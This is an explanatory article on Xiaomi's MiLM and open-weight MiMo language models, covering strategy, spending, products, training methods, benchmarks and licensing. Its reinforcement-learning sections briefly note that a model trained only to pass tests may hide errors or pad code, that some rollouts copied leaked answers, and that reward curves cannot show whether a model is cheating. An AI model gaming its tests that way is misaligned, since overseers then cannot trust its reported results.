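# Xiaomi's large language models: MiLM and the open-weight MiMo series

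## Why Xiaomi builds language models: MiLM, the money and the team

Xiaomi is a Chinese company that makes smartphones, home appliances and electric cars. Since 2023 it has also developed large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its first family, MiLM, consisted of fairly small models for Xiaomi's own products. In 2025 the company began a second family, MiMo. Anyone can download most of the MiMo models, and the larger ones compete with those of specialist AI laboratories. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which Xiaomi released in September 2026, had the highest score of any open model that month on tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (杨, 2026, *小米Q3财报出炉*), but it has since lost first place.

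Xiaomi pays for this work with hardware sales. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* reports revenue of RMB457.3 billion (roughly $66 billion), about nine-tenths of it from phones, cars, and household and lifestyle products. The company shipped 165.2 million phones and delivered 411,082 cars that year, and its platform connected another 1.08 billion devices.

A company in that position does not have to train its own models. In 2023 the phone maker Oppo was building on a model from Alibaba, and its rival Honor was working with outside suppliers, while Huawei had connected its voice assistant to its own model, Pangu. Wu's *In China's battle for AI, Huawei hands in its results first* describes the voice assistant as the entry point that links all of a brand's devices. On that view, a phone maker that uses another company's model depends on a supplier for the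 part that connects its products. Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder and chief executive, hoped in a January 2026 post for a "grand convergence" that year of Xiaomi's own chip, operating system and AI model in a single device, according to Gasgoo's *Lei Jun*.

A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. A *token* is the unit of text a model reads and writes, roughly a short word or part of one. *Pre-training* is the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. In *reinforcement learning*, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Developers use this method mainly to produce *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A model has *open weights* if anyone can download its trained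 parameters and run it, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code.

### MiLM

Xiaomi set up a dedicated language-model team in April 2023. Soon afterwards, Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, told investors that the team belonged to the company's AI laboratory and drew on more than 1,200 AI specialists. He said Xiaomi would tie its models to its own business rather than build general models as OpenAI did. In line with this policy, Lei said in his annual speech that August that Xiaomi would concentrate on light models that run on the device itself, as Lv (2023) reports in *Xiaomi’s Large Language Model Is Making Good Progress, CEO Says*. *Xiaomi to Continue its Quest for High-end Products With Big Models* (Zou, 2023) quotes Lei presenting this as the difference between Xiaomi and the internet companies.

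The policy follows from the limited memory of phones. In a common storage format, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 1.3 billion parameters needs about 2.6 gigabytes of memory, which a good phone can spare. A model with 6.4 billion needs nearly 13 gigabytes, more than many phones have in total. Compression reduces these figures but also lowers quality somewhat. A model that runs on the phone can answer without a network connection and uses none of the company's server time.

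The larger MiLM model was nevertheless the first to become publicly known. MiLM-6B, with 6.4 billion parameters, appeared in August 2023 on the leaderboards of two Chinese tests, C-Eval and CMMLU. Both are multiple-choice exams with four options per question, so guessing earns about 25 out of 100. They cover school, university and professional subjects and measure how much a model knows and how well it understands Chinese. MiLM-6B averaged 60.2 on C-Eval, which put it tenth overall and first among models of its size. On CMMLU it averaged 60.37 "zero-shot", with only the question shown, and a lower 57.17 "five-shot", with five worked examples before each question, although the examples are meant to help.

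The average score hides a good deal of variation. Lv wrote of high accuracy in all 20 science and technology subjects on C-Eval, but that is generous. 阿思達克's *小米-W(01810.HK)大模型MiLM-6B首次曝光* gives a range of 42 to 71.7 across subject groups and levels of difficulty. The scores also matter less now, because neither exam tests whether a model can write a program or operate a phone, the kind of work Xiaomi now builds models to do.

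A smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, fitted the policy, and Xiaomi had it running on a phone by the time of the August speech. Lei claimed that in some uses it came close to a 6-billion-parameter model running in the cloud (on remote servers). Neither Lv's nor TechNode's account of the speech gives a test score for this claim, and Lei could have chosen the uses that favoured the smaller model. The claim is plausible, since small models often match larger ones on narrow jobs such as summarising a message, but it is not very informative.

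In May 2024 Xiaomi announced that MiLM had completed its regulatory filing, which Chinese rules require before a public launch. The company planned to bring the model gradually into cars, phones and home products, according to Pandaily's *Xiaomi's AI Large Model MiLM Officially Passes the Record*. The second generation, MiLM2, followed in November. Its models ranged from 0.3 billion to 30 billion parameters, so that Xiaomi could match the size to each product's memory and computing power. *Xiaomi's Second-Generation Large Language Model MiLM2* reports an average improvement of 45 percent over the first generation. That figure comes from Xiaomi's own tests and can't be compared with the C-Eval scores.

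### From MiLM to MiMo

At 30 billion parameters, the largest MiLM2 model was already far too big for a phone. Within weeks, press reports pointed to a larger ambition. In December 2024 the Chinese outlet Jiemian reported that Xiaomi was building a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, the processors on which developers train language models. Wu, in *Xiaomi accelerates AI push with 10,000-GPU cluster*, relied on insiders, who said that the project had been under way for several months and that Lei had a leading role in it. Wu called 10,000 GPUs the basic requirement in China for developing cutting-edge models. The language-model team had started with 6,500, a number that TechNode (2024) dates to April 2023. (Jiemian's English text places the founding of the team in 2024, which the statements Lei and Lu made in 2023 rule out.)

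Xiaomi did not comment on the report. In its 2024 results, Xiaomi (2025) wrote that it had increased spending on AI infrastructure and was working on a foundation model, a general model on which a company can build many products. This is consistent with Jiemian's story, but the results do not confirm the figure of 10,000 GPUs, which comes only from the press.

The first reports about Luo Fuli appeared in the same weeks. Luo had been one of the main developers of DeepSeek-V2, an open model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, according to Pandaily's *Xiaomi Is Building A GPU Cluster*, and had also worked on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, according to heise's *Xiaomi's new AI model*. Xiaomi hired Luo in 2025 to lead MiMo, and Luo still held the post in November 2026. Luo had helped to build large open models on a limited budget, which Xiaomi could not have learned to do from its work on MiLM.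 In December 2025, DIGITIMES reported that Luo saw Xiaomi's advantage as a scientific research culture and an ability to turn models into products.

A new group at Xiaomi, the LLM-Core team, released the first MiMo model in spring 2025. MiMo-7B had 7 billion parameters, only slightly more than MiLM-6B, but the team had built it for reasoning in mathematics and programming rather than for a particular device, as Gizmochina reported at the time. Later models were much larger. MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, has 309 billion parameters, and MiMo-V2-Pro, released in March 2026, has more than a trillion, though it uses only 42 billion of them for each token. Both are too large to fit on a phone. Xiaomi was now building general models, despite what Lu had said in 2023.

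Part of the reason is commercial. MiMo-V2-Pro first appeared without Xiaomi's name on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, and it had processed more than 1.5 trillion tokens there by the day after its official launch. Park and Baptista reported for Reuters that day that price wars had made chatbots a poor business in China, while agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little prompting, use far more tokens and so could bring in more revenue. A company can sell such a model to outside developers and also use it in its own products.

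Lei said that more than half of the MiMo-V2-Pro team held doctorates or came from Peking University or Tsinghua, China's two leading universities, and that the team's average age was 25. Luo was born in 1995.

### The money

News reports easily confuse two sets of figures for Xiaomi's spending. The larger set covers all of the company's research and development, including cars and phone chips. Xiaomi spent RMB105.5 billion on this between 2021 and 2025, including RMB33.1 billion in 2025, and expects to spend more than RMB200 billion between 2026 and 2030. Lu forecast about RMB40 billion for 2026, as TechNode (2025) reported. Xiaomi spent RMB27.4 billion in the first nine months of that year, so to meet the forecast it would have to spend RMB12.6 billion in the last quarter, over a third more than in any earlier quarter of the year.

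The smaller set of figures covers AI. In March 2026 Lei promised at least RMB60 billion ($8.7 billion) over three years for large models, robots and AI applications. The figure for 2026 was more than RMB16 billion. Park and Baptista describe this as a budget for AI research, but the Chinese news site 环球网 says it covers both research and capital investment, which would include computers and buildings. If 2026 is the first of the three years and Xiaomi spends little more than RMB16 billion in it, the next two must average nearly RMB22 billion.

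Xiaomi said in its results for the third quarter of 2026 that AI accounted for more than 30 percent of its research and development expenses in the first nine months of the year. That is at least RMB8.2 billion, excluding capital investment, and it is the best guide to what the company has already spent rather than what it plans to spend. The AI total also includes robotics, so the amount spent on MiMo is unknown.

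Xiaomi has kept this up through a bad year. Third-quarter net profit fell 68 percent from a year earlier, mainly because of stiffer competition and rising prices for memory chips and other components, according to Yicai's *Xiaomi’s Third-Quarter Profit Plunges 68% as Memory Chip Costs Keep Rising* (2026). Research spending still grew, but by only 2 percent. Company-wide research staff fell from 26,048 in March, which Xiaomi called a record, to 23,185 at the end of September. Lu told investors that high memory prices had not changed the company's strategic investments and that spending on AI, chips and robots would keep rising.

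Sales of the models cover little of their cost so far. Xiaomi's *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* includes MiMo's revenue in "other related businesses", which brought in RMB1.0 billion for the quarter, so MiMo accounted for less than one percent of the company's revenue. Lu, the company's president, said that AI revenue and developers' use of the models both grew in the next quarter, but gave no figures for either, as 杨 (2026) pointed out in *1072亿元，小米集团最新“成绩单”出炉*. For now, the case for MiMo depends on what it can do for the phones, cars and appliances.

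### What the models are for

Xiao AI, Xiaomi's voice assistant, is the product with the widest reach. It had 110 million monthly users in August 2023, when Xiaomi began testing a version that used a language model, and 175.9 million in September 2026. Xiaomi added MiMo to the assistant with HyperOS 4, an operating system released as a test version in August 2026. MiMo plans tasks across several apps or devices and generates content. The user count is a poor measure of how many people use MiMo because it includes owners of phones with older software.

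Xiaomi has also returned to running models on the phone itself, with a small MiMo model on the Xiaomi 18 Fold, a folding phone from late 2026. It has shown a prototype computer, the AI Cube, that uses three Xiaomi-designed chips to run a model of 120 billion parameters alongside one of 3 billion. The driver-assistance system in its 2026 SU7 sedan builds on MiMo-Embodied, a version of MiMo for machines that move in the physical world.

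Miclaw is a phone agent that Xiaomi opened to invited testers in March 2026. *Xiaomi to Invest Over USD8.7 Billion in AI During Next Three Years* (Zhang, 2026) described it as deeply integrated with the operating system. Given a request, miclaw works out what the user wants, chooses among the phone's own tools, opens apps, operates other Xiaomi devices, and remembers the user's needs for next time. A research note by the broker Dongxing Securities, summarised by 环球网, counts more than 50 system tools and device services that miclaw can call on by itself. The broker sees miclaw's advantage over other companies' Android agents in permissions that only the maker of the system can grant. These permissions also make miclaw's mistakes more serious. In its annual results, Xiaomi states one condition on them, that miclaw acts "upon authorization", but does not explain how often the agent must ask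 or what happens to the memory it builds up.

Xiaomi introduced Miloco, short for Xiaomi Local Copilot, as a system for the home in November 2025. The first version used MiMo-VL-Miloco, a model that interprets images from household cameras, to respond to what people in a room were doing. Miloco 2.0, released in June 2026, is open source, and Xiaomi advertises it as a system that "remembers, recognizes people, and takes action".

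People without a Xiaomi device can also use MiMo. In June 2026, Xiaomi directed ordinary users to a website, MiMo Studio, and offered developers a paid connection to its servers or the downloadable weights (Xiaomi, 2026). It had no separate MiMo app and warned users against unofficial ones.

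## How the MiMo models are built and trained

Xiaomi's method has changed with each generation of MiMo. In 2025, the LLM-Core team focused on selecting pre-training text for MiMo-7B. It then reduced the computation needed to process long inputs with MiMo-V2-Flash, and spent millions of dollars on reinforcement learning (RL) for MiMo-V2.6. Most of the published test scores come from the team's own technical reports.

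### MiMo-7B: text chosen for reasoning

In early 2025 most successful RL work started from fairly large models, such as those with 32 billion parameters. *MiMo* (2025), the report on MiMo-7B, argues that the success of RL depends on the reasoning potential a model already has from pre-training. The team therefore looked for text in which someone works through a problem. Common tools for extracting text from web pages often lose equations and program code, so the team wrote its own. It also trained small language models to judge page quality, because simpler filters threw out good mathematical pages.

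The team pre-trained MiMo-7B on about 25 trillion tokens, starting with a broad mix of text and then moving to one that was about 70 percent mathematics and code. In the last stage, answers written by other reasoning models made up about 10 percent of the material, and the team increased the amount of text the model could handle at once from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens.

A language model normally produces one token at a time. MiMo-7B also learned to predict tokens further ahead, using a small extra layer. When the model runs, copies of this layer draft the next few tokens with little compute, and the main model checks the draft in a single pass and keeps the tokens that match its own predictions. This saves a reasoning model a lot of time. On a set of competition problems, the first drafted token passed about 90 percent of the time and the third more than 75 percent.

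For RL the team collected 100,000 mathematics problems and 30,000 programming problems that a computer can check. It used a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), as it did for the later models. The model makes a group of attempts, or *rollouts*, at each problem. A rollout's *advantage* is how far its score is above or below the group's average. Training makes the tokens in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely. If all the rollouts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

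Hard programming problems often had this effect because the usual reward required a program to pass every test. The team adopted partial credit from the International Olympiad in Informatics. It grouped each problem's tests by how often various models passed them and gave each difficulty level its own score. The team's strict scheme awards points only for levels passed in full, while its soft scheme awards points for every test passed. If the easy tests are worth one point in total and the hard tests two, a program that passes all the easy tests and half the hard ones gets one point under the strict scheme and two under the soft scheme.

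The finished MiMo-7B scored 68.2 on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and 55.4 on the 2025 problems. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored 63.6 and 50.7. On two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, MiMo-7B scored 57.8 and 49.3, and o1-mini scored 53.8 and 46.8. These were good results for a model with 7 billion parameters, though MiMo-V2-Flash reached 94.1 on the 2025 AIME problems within the year. In the report's summary, Xiaomi also claims an advantage over o1-mini in general reasoning, but the report's figures don't support this. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, MiMo-7B scored 58.6 and o1-mini 80.3.

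The argument about pre-training has stronger support. Before any RL, MiMo-7B scored 24.3 on the 2025 AIME problems, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.3. Some of that lead probably came from the solutions written by other models rather than from better web text.

### MiMo-V2-Flash: cheaper long inputs and several teachers

MiMo-V2-Flash is a *mixture of experts* model that uses only 15 billion of its 309 billion parameters for each token. Nearly every layer contains 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token. This greatly reduces computation, but all the parameters must still fit in memory.

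The other large saving is in *attention*, the operation a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. If every layer uses the whole text, the work for each new token grows with the length of the text, and so does the cache, the memory that holds intermediate results for earlier tokens. Both become large for agents, because their instructions, files and results can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), 39 of the model's 48 layers use only the latest 128 tokens, and the other nine use the whole text.

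MiMo-V2.6-Pro goes slightly further, applying the 128-token limit to 60 of its 70 layers, according to its technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). With one million tokens of text, 70 full layers would cover 70 million positions for each new token. The actual design covers 10 × 1,000,000 + 60 × 128 = 10,007,680, or about a seventh. Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026) gives the same fraction for the previous generation's cache. Longer text can't increase the saving much, because the ten full layers already account for almost all of the remaining work.

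The team tested 128-token windows on a model with 32 billion parameters and found that they improved it, provided that each layer could also give earlier tokens little or no weight. On MRCR, which tests whether a model can find particular items in a long text, the version with these windows scored 34.4, compared with 32.5 for the version with only full layers. Windows of 512 tokens did much worse, at 19.6. The team guesses that a very short window forces the layers to divide the work clearly, with the full layers handling everything distant. But the experiments used only about a hundredth of the training text used for MiMo-V2-Flash, and the team calls its exploration of designs preliminary. The finished model scored 45.7 on MRCR, slightly above the much larger Kimi-K2-Thinking but below DeepSeek-V3.2 at 55.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 89.7.

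The report's other new idea is a way to combine specialist models after pre-training. Improving a model in one subject often makes it worse in another, so the team trained separate specialists in subjects such as coding, web search and mathematics. It then combined their abilities through *distillation*, in which one model learns from the outputs or scores of another. The student model writes its own answer, and the specialist for that subject, acting as teacher, scores every token. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability for the token and the student's. If the teacher's probability is 0.6 and the student's is 0.3, the score is about +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher's is 0.1, the score is about −1.10. By default, the team adds the ordinary advantage for the whole answer to this score.

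Scoring every token gives the student much more information than a single mark at the end, and because the student writes the answers, the corrections address its own mistakes. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software, distillation raised the student's score from 67.8 to 73.4, close to the best teacher's 74.2. On the 2025 AIME problems, the student scored slightly higher than its teacher. The report's claim that the method preserves the best teacher's performance in every subject is overstated, because the student scored 45.4 in web search against the teacher's 51.7, and its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

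### MiMo-V2.6: a large reinforcement-learning run

Xiaomi reported that the trillion-parameter MiMo-V2-Pro ranked eighth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. MiMo-V2.6-Pro is about the same size. The smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash has 310 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active. Both V2.6 models accept images and sound as well as text.

The team pre-trained Pro on 30 trillion tokens and Flash on 48 trillion. It then mid-trained the models on data that included many records of agents at work, and extended the maximum text length to one million tokens. Next, it trained them briefly on example answers and then used reinforcement learning (RL).

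Each RL step used 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts per task, or about 25,000 rollouts. Rollouts averaged between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens, so the model was trained on whole jobs with many tool calls rather than on short answers. Franzen's *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026) reports that both models completed 30 steps, or about 750,000 rollouts, in under six days. Luo Fuli thought it was probably the largest single RL run on an open model so far, according to 凤凰网's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026).

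The run cost about $2.62 million for Pro and $850,000 for Flash, or roughly $3.50 and $1.10 per rollout. For Pro, producing the rollouts and updating the model each accounted for about 44 percent of the cost, and grading accounted for the remaining 13 percent. Later steps were more expensive, probably because rollouts grew longer during training. 凤凰网's *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026) recorded a cost of $806,349 for Pro after 12 steps, or about $67,000 a step, so the other 18 averaged about $101,000. These figures exclude pre-training, which for Pro involved roughly 300 times as many tokens.

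Coding made up 68 percent of the tasks. Visual design accounted for 13 percent, general tool use for 12, cybersecurity for 4 and following long contexts for 3. The team also varied the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and memory, so that the model would not learn habits that work in only one program. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on four simple harnesses and tested it on three others, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The skills carried over, and the average score on these three rose from about 50 to 66 percent.

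During RL the team froze the router, which assigns tokens to experts. In an earlier run where the router was trained, the load became very uneven. In the layer that the team tracked, the busiest expert's load rose from 6 to 16 times the average within 20 steps, while the share of experts with less than a tenth of the average load rose from 0.5 to 22 percent. Uneven load is a problem because the experts sit on different GPUs, and an overloaded GPU slows down the rest or runs out of memory.

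To find the cause, the team reset only the router to its original state after those 20 steps. The load evened out almost completely and the test scores did not change, so the changes to the router had caused the imbalance without measurably improving the model. Freezing the router kept the load steady over a full run, though small batches could still be uneven enough to crash the training.

### Ranking the successful rollouts

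Automatic tests show whether a program works, but not whether its code is good. A model trained only to pass tests may learn to hide errors or add code for cases nobody asked about. The team therefore also used AI graders to judge code quality.

For some coding tasks that the model usually solves, an agent first studies a set of earlier attempts and writes criteria for that task. A grader then scores each new rollout on its solution and its process. The reward is the test result, 0 or 1, multiplied by both scores. Failed rollouts still get no reward, but successful ones now get different rewards, so the model can learn even when all 16 rollouts pass.

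For the remaining coding tasks, the grader compares all the rollouts in a group and ranks the successful ones. It considers whether the approach suits the problem, whether the change is complete and no larger than necessary, whether it has unwanted effects elsewhere, and whether it fits the style of the existing code. Each successful rollout receives a quality factor *f*, greater than 0 and at most 1, which changes its advantage *A* as follows:

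new *A* = λ × *f* × *A*, where λ = (sum of *A*) / (sum of *f* × *A*), with both sums over the successful rollouts only

If two of four rollouts pass, the average reward is 0.5, so each pass has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure has −0.5. If the two passes have quality factors of 1 and 0.5, λ is 1 / 0.75, or 1.33, and their advantages become +0.67 and +0.33. The better solution now has twice the influence of the other, but their advantages still add up to 1, and the failures stay at −0.5.

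Without λ, the passes would have fallen to +0.5 and +0.25, and the failures would have outweighed them. Too much negative pressure of this kind can make a model's output increasingly random. The team caps λ and then shifts all the advantages so that they average zero. Before any of these calculations, it counts rollouts that copied a leaked answer as failures.

The team compared training with and without this ranking, using Flash and coding tasks only. Without it, rollouts quickly became longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate stopped improving reliably. With it, the pass rate kept rising up to step 52 and length grew slowly. Separate reviews found that code changes were smaller and more precise with ranking. This is decent evidence that ranking helps, but the experiment used much smaller batches than the main run, and the report gives no numbers for the reviews.

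After RL, the team again distilled specialist teachers into each model, partly to add skills that are hard to score automatically, such as developing large games and doing scientific research. In some of this training, the student starts partway through a recorded task and writes only the next turn, so it does not have to redo the earlier work.

### Results

DeepSWE tests models on long programming tasks. During RL, Pro's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 and Flash's from 48.7 to 65.7. After the last round of distillation, Pro scored 71.9 and Flash 67.9.

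On this test, most of V2.6-Pro's improvement over the previous model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, came before RL, although Franzen calls RL the biggest technical story behind V2.6. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 19.0. V2.6-Pro was already 39 points ahead when RL began, and RL added another 14.

*MiMo-V2.6* compares the finished model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores below exclude cybersecurity. Xiaomi designed the last two tests itself.

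| Test | Type of task | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long programming jobs | 71.9 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| ProgramBench | Rebuilding a program from its compiled form | 26.5 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 34.9 | 49.0 | 39.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work, older version | 89.9 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| AutomationBench | Workflows across business software | 53.1 | 50.3 | 45.8 |
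| Toolathlon-Verified | Long tasks with many tools | 76.9 | 80.6 | 74.9 |
| JobBench | Workplace tasks | 62.0 | 65.7 | 45.4 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks | 31.6 | 31.6 | 30.8 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer | 82.0 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| GDPval-AA 2.1 | Professional documents (rating) | 1673 | 1708 | 1588 |
| MiMo Code Bench | Programming | 63.2 | 68.6 | 59.3 |
| MiMo Visual Coding | Websites and other visual work | 72.3 | 70.0 | 73.4 |

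Pro beats GPT-5.6 Sol on eight of the twelve tests but beats Opus 5 on only three. It trails Opus 5 by the most on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (14 points) and ProgramBench (10.5 points). All three models score around 89 on the older version of Terminal-Bench, but their scores differ clearly on the newer, harder version. Pro also trails both rivals at turning software flaws into working attacks.

Pro scored 46 on the independent Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis in September 2026, the highest of any open-weight model. Opus 5 scored 50.7, a clearer lead than in much of Xiaomi's table. 凤凰网 reported that the index that week also included GPT-6 Astra, at 52.8, and Claude Fable 5.1, at 53, neither of which is in Xiaomi's table. Pro's main strength was its price. The tests cost $0.13 per task, compared with $3.74 for xAI's Grok 4.7, which had the same score.

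Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was the top open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on December 3, 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Xiaomi's next model, MiMo-V3, will have a new architecture, Luo announced in September 2026, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi’s MiMo-V3 to adopt new architecture as HySparse2 cuts long-context costs* (2026). Its central component, HySparse2, is meant to further reduce the computation and memory that long texts require and to improve the model's ability to find information in them, which was a weakness of MiMo-V2-Flash. At one million tokens, it cuts the computation needed to read the input by a factor of 5.02 and the cache by a factor of 4.5. TechNode does not name the baseline for these figures, but it is probably Xiaomi's current design, since that already shrinks the cache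 about sevenfold compared with full attention. If so, the new cache would be about a thirtieth of the size that full attention requires.

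## What Xiaomi publishes and what it keeps

Xiaomi has released the weights of most MiMo models, but much less of the data and code behind them. The table lists the main releases, with a dash marking any unconfirmed point. A *base model* has been pre-trained but not yet trained to follow instructions or act as an agent.

| Model | Date | Weights | Licence | Technical report | Training data | Training code |
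|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiLM-6B | August 2023 | No | None | No | No | No |
| MiMo-7B | April 2025 | Yes, with base model | MIT | Yes | Description only | No |
| MiMo-VL (text and images) | 2025 | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | December 2025 | Yes, with base model | MIT | Yes | General description only | No |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | March 2026 | No | Proprietary | Product page only | No | No |
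| MiMo-V2.5 and V2.5-Pro | April 2026 | Yes, with base models | MIT | Model card only | No | No |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Flash | September 2026 | Yes, without base models at launch | – | Yes | About 7,000 RL tasks | RL framework only |

### MiLM and MiMo-7B

Xiaomi almost certainly never released the weights of MiLM-6B. The model had a GitHub page, and DIGITIMES quoted Xiaomi's description of the model from it in August 2023. But the leaderboard in Li, Zhang, Koto and colleagues' *CMMLU* (2023) lists MiLM-6B and the smaller MiLM-1.3B under "Models with Limited Access", its category for models that are neither open source nor available as a public service. The same leaderboard includes a rival's model from October 2024, so Xiaomi had more than a year to correct the entry.

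Reports disagree about MiMo-7B's licence because Xiaomi licenses the weights and the code differently. The model card, *MiMo-7B-RL-Zero*, puts the weights under the MIT licence, while the GitHub repository, *MiMo*, puts the code under Apache 2.0. The difference matters little to most users because both licences allow commercial use. Apache 2.0 also includes an explicit patent licence and requires people to mark the files they change.

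Xiaomi released MiMo-7B at four stages of training, so researchers can see what each stage added. RL alone raised the base model's score on the 2025 AIME problems from 24.3 to 46.3, training on example answers alone raised it to 44.3, and the two together raised it to 55.4. An update on May 30, 2025 scored 70.2 after the team expanded the example answers from about 500,000 to 6 million, according to Xiaomi's *MiMo-7B-RL*. The collection on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, includes these five versions and the technical report, but not the 130,000 problems the team used for RL.

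### What the MIT licence permits

The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the material, provided that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. It has no warranty, no end date and no ban on particular uses. When Xiaomi open-sourced V2.5, it said that companies could run the models commercially and train them further without asking for permission.

Xiaomi cannot take back a model that it has released in this way. The weights are files that work on any powerful enough computer without contact with Xiaomi. The company can delete its download page or choose a stricter licence for the next model, but people who already have the files can keep using and sharing them.

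After Xiaomi retired V2.5, anyone who had downloaded the model could keep using it, but customers of the paid service could not. Xiaomi ended that service at 10 a.m. Beijing time on October 21, 2026, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026). A week earlier, it had begun redirecting V2.5-Pro requests to V2.6-Pro and V2.5 requests to V2.6-Flash. Prices stayed the same, and Xiaomi said the new models were better, but customers who had tested their products with V2.5 were now using a different model.

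Copies certainly exist outside Xiaomi. The model card, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, showed 59,152 downloads in one month before the retirement, although one user can account for many downloads. Few of these users were running the model at home, because V2.5-Pro takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter and Xiaomi's sample instructions spread it over 16 GPUs. Companies, universities and hosting services therefore probably hold most of the working copies. Dangerous flaws can also persist, because Xiaomi can fix them in its own service but not in other people's copies.

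### Hunter Alpha and the closed models

In March 2026, Xiaomi anonymously tested an early version of MiMo-V2-Pro on OpenRouter under the name "Hunter Alpha". The model led the site's daily usage chart on several days, and many users took it for a new DeepSeek model, according to The Decoder's report on MiMo-V2.5-Pro. After a week, Xiaomi revealed that the model was its own. Xiaomi ran a similar test of MiMo-V2-Omni, a companion model for images, video and sound, under the name "Healer Alpha", according to the Wikipedia article *Xiaomi MiMo*.

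The test gave Xiaomi feedback that benchmarks could not, from developers who did not know that a phone maker had built the model. The apps that used it most were all coding tools. The drawback was that users did not know whose model they were sending their text and code to.

Xiaomi then sold V2-Pro as a service without releasing the weights, an exception among its main language models since 2025. It charged $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for requests of up to 256,000 tokens, and twice as much for longer ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25. On April 28, five days after public testing of V2.5 began, Xiaomi released the weights of V2.5-Pro, which is about the same size as V2-Pro and performs better. V2-Pro itself was still missing from Xiaomi's Hugging Face collections in September.

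Speech generation is the other exception. One version of MiMo-V2.5-TTS has preset voices, another creates a voice from a written description, and a third clones a voice from a short recording. All three run only on Xiaomi's servers, although The Decoder notes that the matching speech-recognition model is open. Xiaomi probably keeps them closed partly for commercial reasons, since the risk of fraud would be a good reason to withhold the voice-cloning version but does not explain why the version with preset voices is also closed.

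### What open weights leave out

Xiaomi describes V2.5-Pro as "fully open-sourced" and lists the weights, the model card and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The European Open Source AI Index, which the Dutch Research Council supports, applies a stricter standard and checks whether outsiders can also get a model's data, code and documentation. Its entry on MiMo-V2-Flash, titled *MiMo*, dates from March 2026.

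V2-Flash does well on access. Xiaomi has released both the base model and the finished model under the MIT licence, and a technical report outlines the hardware and architecture. The index found no training code, no peer-reviewed paper and no datasheet, the standard document setting out a dataset's origin and contents. Xiaomi describes the data for pre-training and later stages only in general terms.

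The training data is the most important omission, because without it nobody outside Xiaomi can check whether the training text included copyrighted books, personal information or questions from the tests Xiaomi reports scores on. V2.5-Pro comes with even less documentation than V2-Flash. Its model card gives the architecture, the test results and a total of 27 trillion training tokens, and Xiaomi tells researchers to cite the card itself. Xiaomi again published a full technical report for V2.6, but *MiMo-V2.6* still names only broad categories of pre-training text, such as web pages, books, academic papers and code.

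### What Xiaomi added with V2.6

Xiaomi let the public watch the RL runs for V2.6 before it released either model. TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026) reported that a web page showed rewards, the number of rollouts, the time per step, test scores and the running cost, all taken straight from the training logs. Developers usually publish such curves afterwards, if at all, when they can leave out a run that went badly, which is harder to do with a live feed. But Xiaomi still selected which summary figures to show, and viewers cannot tell from a rising reward curve whether the model is solving its tasks or cheating on them.

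The release also included tools for other people's experiments: Xiaomi's RL framework, a simple harness, and about 7,000 tasks with the checkers that score them. About 3,000 are programming tasks, which are checked by automatic tests. Another 2,000 involve building websites, which the checker grades on appearance. There are 1,000 office tasks, which a language model marks against a list of criteria, and 1,000 cybersecurity tasks with fixed rules for success. About 1,000 more involve composing music.

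Alongside them, Xiaomi released a model small enough for modest hardware. The team trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, on 77.4 billion tokens generated by MiMo, then ran RL separately for each subject. The table shows some of the scores on public tests. The first two involve repairing software, and the others are the command-line, business and workplace tests that Xiaomi also used to compare V2.6-Pro with its rivals.

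| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | After distillation from MiMo | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 |
| AutomationBench | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| JobBench | 2.6 | 18.3 | 25.2 |

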